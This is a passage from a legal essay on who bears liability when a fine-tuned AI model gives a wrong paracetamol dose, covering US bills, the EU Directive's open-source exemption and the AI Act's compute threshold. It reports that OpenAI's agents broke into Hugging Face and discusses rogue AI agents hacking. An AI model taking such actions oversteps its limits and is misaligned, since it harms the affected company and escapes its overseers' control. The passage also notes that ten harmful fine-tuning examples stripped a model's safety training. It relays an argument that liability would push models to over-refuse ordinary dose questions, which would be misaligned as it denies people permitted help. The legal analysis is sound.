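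B would probably be a developer under the bill in any case, because the term includes anyone who "designs" an AI system, and the bill defines design to include choosing training data and fine-tuning. A would escape strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, unless it had authorised B's fine-tuning or its own model had contributed to the wrong dose. Even without the exemption, the woman would have to prove that A's product was defective when A sold or distributed it. If A published a sound model and B later taught it the wrong dose, her strict liability claim against A should fail.

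A separate rule would help her if A were liable but bankrupt, or beyond the court's reach. She could then recover from a deployer whatever A would have owed, and the deployer could try to recover the money from A.

The bill has not become law. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It has since gained supporters, including Senator Peter Welch, who joined in March 2026 according to the policy tracker PolicyRisk. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Members have since proposed other liability bills. Under the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, third parties could sue AI developers more easily (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A proposal from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make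 both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

### Dangerous parts that someone else adds

A developer may also have to warn about what others will do to its product. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold the US Navy pumps, turbines and blowers that needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work. They delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the manufacturers, who argued that they had not made or sold the asbestos that caused the harm.

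The Supreme Court ruled for the families by six votes to three. It held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part that makes the combined product dangerous for its intended uses, the manufacturer knows or should know of the danger, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise it. The court refused to impose a duty merely because the manufacturer could foresee that someone might add a dangerous part. The decision applies only to maritime cases, and state courts don't have to follow it.

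Unlike the Navy's pumps, A's model doesn't require the dangerous addition, because it is useful without B's health examples. *DeVries* would apply more naturally to a developer that releases a raw model, one that can predict text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Most businesses can't use such a model without further training, and its developer knows what can go wrong. Even then, the developer could argue that B, an expert buyer, already knew the danger. Hacker and Holweg suggest a wider duty without relying on *DeVries*. They argue that developers may have to warn about widespread modification and build safeguards against foreseeable alteration and misuse. They cite a 1995 Ohio decision under which failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect.

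### One third of the original compute

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

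The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines gives the same one-third rule and states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes.

A standard estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter per token, a token being a short piece of text. Roughly two of the six run the text through the model, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose A's model has 70 billion parameters and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

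6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. B fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens, roughly as much text as 400 books:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

B is therefore 100,000 times below the threshold. B would need five trillion tokens to reach it, which is more text about health than a company could plausibly collect.

Compute is a poor measure of danger because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its abilities. A little further training can change which abilities the model uses and which requests it refuses. In a 2023 experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened its safeguards, though less severely. Hacker and Holweg add that even minimal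 fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. B's error could occur without emergent misalignment. A few hundred examples with the wrong maximum might be enough to cause it, and training on corrected examples would take no more compute.

The one-third rule is meant to spare small companies paperwork designed for large developers, which is sensible, but liability law decides who pays after an injury. According to the Commission's FAQ, the guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act. B would therefore have only a weak argument that they set the product safety threshold to which Article 4(18) refers, because a non-binding guideline on who must document a model is hardly a safety rule on substantial modification. Even if a court accepted that argument, B would remain liable for a product it had developed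 itself.

### Testing the original against the modified model

Hacker and Holweg would treat a modifier as a provider if it exceeded the one-third compute threshold or if a structured review found a major new risk. The review, which they call "consequence scanning", examines how a change could harm each group of people it affects. They take it from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually not be a substantial modification, but fine-tuning on biased data could be, however small the dataset. On this test, B's health model would probably be a substantial modification, because a wrong dose is an obvious and serious danger in a product meant for patients.

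Hacker and Holweg would also give new providers under the AI Act the same status as new manufacturers under the Directive. This would be simpler for companies than two separate tests, but it could leave gaps if courts treated everyone below the AI Act's threshold as free of liability. Hacker and Holweg accept, however, that a modifier may be a manufacturer under the Directive even if it is not a provider. Another weakness of their test is that the modifier carries out the review itself. A careless company may find no major risk because it didn't look for one, so a court should judge the change by what a competent review would have found.

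One proposal for dividing liability between the companies is to run the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer, the company that modified it would be liable. If the original already produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer would be liable. If both companies contributed, both may owe the full amount. The test results are good evidence of what caused an error, but they don't determine everyone's liability. If A's model already recommended eight grams, A can't claim that the defect arose later. B still sold a defective health model, so the injured woman could sue both.

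Statistical significance is also the wrong standard for models that are usually right. With enough questions, a test can reliably detect an error that occurs once in a million answers, but an error that rare may or may not make a model defective. Suppose A's model gave a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers and B's version did so once in 100. A comparison would show that B had made the error a hundred times more frequent. A court would still have to decide whether A's lower rate was acceptable in a general model, and C's failure to check doses against a table would be a separate issue.

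The comparison requires a copy of the original model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference versions. If a developer had not deposited one, the court would presume that its original model was at fault. The developer could rebut this presumption with documents or by letting a neutral expert examine the model in confidence. They accept that the presumption would need new legislation. The presumption would make the most difference for retired models that the developer had offered only through an interface.

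If A published its weights, B can run the comparison itself. If A's model gave the right dose in tests and B's gave the wrong one, A would have strong evidence that the defect arose later. A could rely on that evidence only if its licence did not count as consent to B's changes. Whether it counted as consent would not matter if the Directive's exemption for free and open-source software covered A's release.

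## Open-weight models and the case for and against upstream liability

Article 2(2) of the European Union's Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If Company A's release of its model met that description, A would owe the woman with the damaged liver nothing under the Directive, even if the model had recommended eight grams of paracetamol from the start. No article defines "free and open-source software" or "commercial activity", so most of the guidance comes from recital 14. In *Software providers beware*, the German lawyer Christina Kiefer says the exemption's scope is debated, like that of a similar exemption in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

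### Open weights and open source

Under recital 14, free and open-source software has openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. Weights published without code or data don't fit this description well. Anyone can run and change the model, but people outside the company can't properly study why it gives a wrong dose without seeing its training data. A developer would reply that the recital doesn't mention data, and that engineers alter the weights when they fine-tune a model. A claimant would answer that weights aren't source code because nobody wrote them or can read them.

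The AI Act's exemption for open models, in Article 53(2), is clearer. It requires the developer to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data. A court could borrow that test, although the Directive doesn't refer to it.

Restrictive licences are easier to judge. A licence that forbids medical advice or commercial use doesn't let everyone run the software freely, so it doesn't meet the recital's wording. A duty to credit the developer probably doesn't disqualify a licence, because it takes away none of the freedoms the recital lists.

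A non-commercial developer that fails this condition may still fall outside the Directive, which covers only products that someone has placed on the market or put into service. Both require a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model for research use only has arguably done neither. But the university can't rely on recital 14, under which uploading free software to an open repository doesn't normally count as making it available on the market. It would also have to prove, under Article 11(1)(a), that it never placed the model on the market.

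### Whether weights are software at all

A developer could try to avoid both conditions by arguing that weights are information, which recital 13 excludes. A file of weights is a long list of numbers that does nothing until another program runs it. Recital 16 gives this argument some support, because under it digital files as such are not products, with an express exception only for files that control machines such as 3D printers.

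The argument is probably weak, though no court has decided the point. A compiled program is also a file that does nothing until a computer runs it, and recital 13 lists AI systems as software. An e-book informs a reader, who then decides what to do, whereas the weights determine what the app does. Even if a file of weights were not a product, A might still be liable as the maker of a component, which can be intangible.

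### Four releases

Under Article 4(7), a supply can be commercial even if it is free, such as when a company hands out products in a sponsoring campaign (recital 26). Under recital 14, supplying software is also commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

The Directive clearly does not cover a hobbyist who adapts a model at home and uploads it to a public repository. She would lose this exemption if she charged for the download, or collected users' personal data and sold it.

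A non-profit laboratory that releases a model is in principle outside the Directive too, unless, under recital 14, it supplies the model as part of a commercial activity. It is unclear how much business a non-profit may do before this exception applies. For example, it might sell support contracts for the model, or give a technology company early access in return for funding the training. Public funding doesn't necessarily keep a model outside the Directive either, because recital 26 treats products made for a publicly financed service as commercial. The Directive might therefore cover a model that a non-profit trains for a public hospital's advice line.

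The most disputed case is a company that gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers. The paid service is plainly commercial. The company would argue that the free download is not, because it earns nothing from the copies and recital 14 protects uploads to open repositories. A claimant would answer that this protection doesn't apply to commercial activity, and that the free download advertises the paid service. The claimant probably has the better argument, because Article 4(7) covers supply in the course of a commercial activity even when the copy is free. The company would have a stronger case if the free model were an old research model unrelated to anything it sells.

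A company whose licence restricts use has the least chance of an exemption. Under the recital's wording, it fails the first condition, and if the release is part of its business, it fails the second as well. A court might, however, overlook mild restrictions, such as a ban on illegal uses. The rule has a perverse effect on non-commercial developers, because a laboratory that forbids unsupervised medical advice out of caution has a weaker claim to the exemption than one that permits everything.

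Courts in the United States would have to draw a similar line, because product liability there applies to commercial sellers and distributors. Ramakrishnan considers a free release arguably commercial if the company hopes to gain from it, for instance by increasing demand for something else it sells, and almost certainly non-commercial otherwise. Ordinary negligence law applies to both kinds of release. He also warns against extending product liability to non-commercial releases, because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product. A hobbyist who put a downloaded model into a free app could then face the same claims as the laboratory that trained it.

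### Building an exempt model into a commercial product

The exemption protects the software's developer but not the companies that build on its work. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that integrates exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

Suppose A is a non-profit laboratory whose release is exempt from the Directive, and its model already gave the wrong dose when A released it. B and C used the model commercially, so each can be liable for A's error. Neither can recover a share from A under Article 14, because that right applies only against companies liable under the Directive. B therefore has good reason to test a free model at least as carefully as one it pays for.

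The woman might still sue A for negligence, since Article 2(4) preserves national rules on fault, but she would have to prove carelessness without the Directive's presumptions. If she had downloaded a hobbyist's model and run it on her own computer, no commercial company would have supplied her with anything, and a negligence claim under national law might be all she had. Article 8(5) allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people whom nobody is liable to pay, but doesn't require them to.

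### When the developer is outside the EU

Now suppose A's release was commercial but A is based in California. A is still liable under the Directive, but the woman might have to enforce a European judgment in an American court. Article 8(1)(c) therefore adds defendants within the Union, the importer and the developer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a fulfilment service provider is liable, meaning a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.

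These roles suit physical goods, but it is hard to say who imported a model's weights when an engineer at B in Munich downloads them from an American server. An importer places a product from outside the EU on the Union market, which means making the first commercial supply there. If A made that first supply by offering the download to Europeans, A placed the model on the market itself and there is no separate importer. B could be the importer if A had never offered the model in Europe and B passed it on unchanged. If B fine-tuned the model and sold its own version, B is a manufacturer anyway.

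The repository that hosted the file is an unlikely defendant. Storing and sending data is not warehousing and dispatching in the ordinary sense. The repository might be a distributor if it supplies models as part of its business. But a distributor is liable only if the injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or its own supplier, and gets neither name within a month.

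An authorised representative is a more promising defendant. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint one, and recital 37 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive extends liability to representatives appointed under other EU laws. But the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from this requirement, so for many downloaded models there may be nobody in Europe to sue except the companies that built products on them.

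### Who shapes the model and who controls it

The policy argument for making upstream developers liable begins with their influence over the model. They choose the training data, decide what the model should refuse and test it before release. If A's training left the model with a wrong maximum dose, every company that builds on it inherits the error.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, defends product liability for AI partly on this ground. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024), she argues that courts should hold the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, the party that can most readily prevent the harm. In her view, developers that disclaim responsibility for products built on their models may still be liable for a defective component, and a change by someone else does not necessarily end their responsibility. In her example, the maker of an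 image generator learns that people are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material and may then have to warn of the danger or build in safeguards.

Sharkey bases this example on *DeVries*, the asbestos case, but the Supreme Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, and an image generator works without abusive material. Her example is therefore better as an argument about what courts should do than as an account of what the Court decided.

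The usual objection to holding developers of open-weight models liable is that they lose control of the model once they release it. Ramakrishnan explains that researchers have not yet found safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. However, developers give up control voluntarily and know the consequences. If losing control were a complete excuse, developers would face the least liability when they released a model in the riskiest way.

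Difficulties of proof already create an incentive of this kind. If a developer offers its model only through an interface, its logs may show that an attacker used the model. If the attacker downloaded the weights instead, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker ran. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability does nothing to offset the advantage this gives developers who publish weights, whereas under negligence a court can ask whether publishing them was reasonable.

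### Harm that other people cause

Developers also object to paying for what other people do with their models. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a university obtains a developer's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He finds it hard to believe that a court would hold the developer strictly liable in either case. Strict liability in such cases would discourage developers from sharing useful models, and the possible misuses are so varied that the risk would be hard to insure.

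Some people in the industry believe that developers should bear no liability for misuse or modification by others, and he calls that position indefensible.

His examples are persuasive against a rule that makes developers pay for all the harm their models enable, but less so against product liability, which requires a defect. A programming tutor that teaches well doesn't become defective if one pupil becomes a thief. Under Article 13(1) of the Directive, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce the liability of a company whose product is defective, but the claimant must still establish the defect. The developer in the university example should escape liability if its weights were sound and the court doesn't treat the developer's permission to modify them as control over the change.

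### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of its use

Another argument for upstream liability is that developers know the most about their models, or could learn the most. Sharkey compares them with drug companies. A regulator reviews a drug before sale, but some dangers appear only when a much larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for these dangers, and what it finds can help the regulator write better rules. She expects product liability to do the same for AI, which is especially useful while governments have few rules for it.

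Ramakrishnan is more doubtful that product liability is the right tool. Sharkey sees an advantage in letting courts examine the product instead of the developer's often opaque practices, but Ramakrishnan fears that this will direct jurors to the wrong question. If A tested its model too little, or released it to a customer who obviously couldn't use it safely, asking the jury to compare alternative designs is an indirect way of judging A's conduct. He prefers negligence as the main basis of liability because it applies to the whole process of training, testing and release. It also gives claimants a reason to investigate that process and publicise what they find.

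The opposing objection is that the downstream firm knows how people will use the product. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, build their proposal around this difference. They separate risks that arise however people behave towards the system from risks that arise when people manipulate it. They also separate systems that are deployed once from those that need constant updating. In their example of a car park that reads number plates, the developer should supply an update when a country changes its plate layout, and the operator should guard against fake plates. For a chatbot that learns continually from its users, they would make both the developer and the operator liable for the risk of manipulation.

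For open models, Kretschmer and colleagues would put liability first on the company that adapts the model to a particular purpose. This makes sense if B's examples introduced the wrong dose, but less so if the figure came from A's training data, because B did nothing to create the error and might reasonably have relied on A's tests. They generally hold the developer responsible for faults in data that nobody manipulated, so their rule for open models may be too favourable to A here. They also argue that developers should escape liability only if they disclose enough about a model's inputs, and releasing only the weights would hardly do that. Their proposal predates the final Directive, which doesn't make the adapter liable first. If A's model was defective and its release was not exempt, the woman could recover everything from A.

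### Who can pay, and the cost to open research

Large developers can often pay damages that downstream firms cannot. Sharkey quotes the California Supreme Court, which observed that a component maker may be the only member of the producing enterprise "reasonably available to the injured plaintiff".

But some upstream developers can pay much more than others, and a university group may have less money than the company that builds on its model. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that heavy burdens on developers favour large firms, which can carry legal risk more easily. Such burdens may also push development towards applications in which someone else is liable.

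Open release has benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Outside researchers generally need the weights to study how a model works internally, and open models can reduce the power of a few large companies. Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. He argues that if a developer had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves using an answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, it would train the model to refuse such questions far too often. Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, legal scholars whom he cites, would instead combine strict liability with subsidies for useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't remove the incentive to refuse particular questions, and that officials could hardly design one for each kind of answer.

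His objection has little force in the paracetamol case, because the model's answer was wrong. For clear malfunctions, he would let a jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour alone, and he is open to a limited form of strict product liability for egregious failures. He and Sharkey would therefore differ fairly little in practice over a model that plainly doubles the maximum dose. They differ more over models that were stolen, used only internally or released without a commercial motive, where he thinks product liability gives the injured person nothing.

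The Directive's exemption partly addresses the concern about research, since it spares hobbyists and most non-profit laboratories. The cost of liability falls mainly on companies that publish weights as part of their business. Those with paid services can spread the cost over them, but a start-up without such income would find it much harder to bear.

### The European Parliament and the US Senate

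European lawmakers are divided over whether the Directive is enough. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence and presuming a causal link in some cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal matters more for open models than for most others, because fault-based claims are what remain against a developer whose release is exempt.

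The dispute returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global AI governance. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended withdrawing the proposal after lawmakers had called for its revival. Socialist and Green members want new rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

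The division is not entirely along party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act lets authorities regulate and fine companies but doesn't provide compensation for injured people. The Directive does, but only for products on the market or in service. Van Sparrentak's demand concerns harm that may happen before that. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

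Several American senators from both parties made a similar push in the autumn. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Such a rule would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who can't cut off a dangerous user or recall a copy. Unless the rule required fault or a defect, these developers could avoid the risk only by withholding the weights of their most capable models, including from outside safety researchers.
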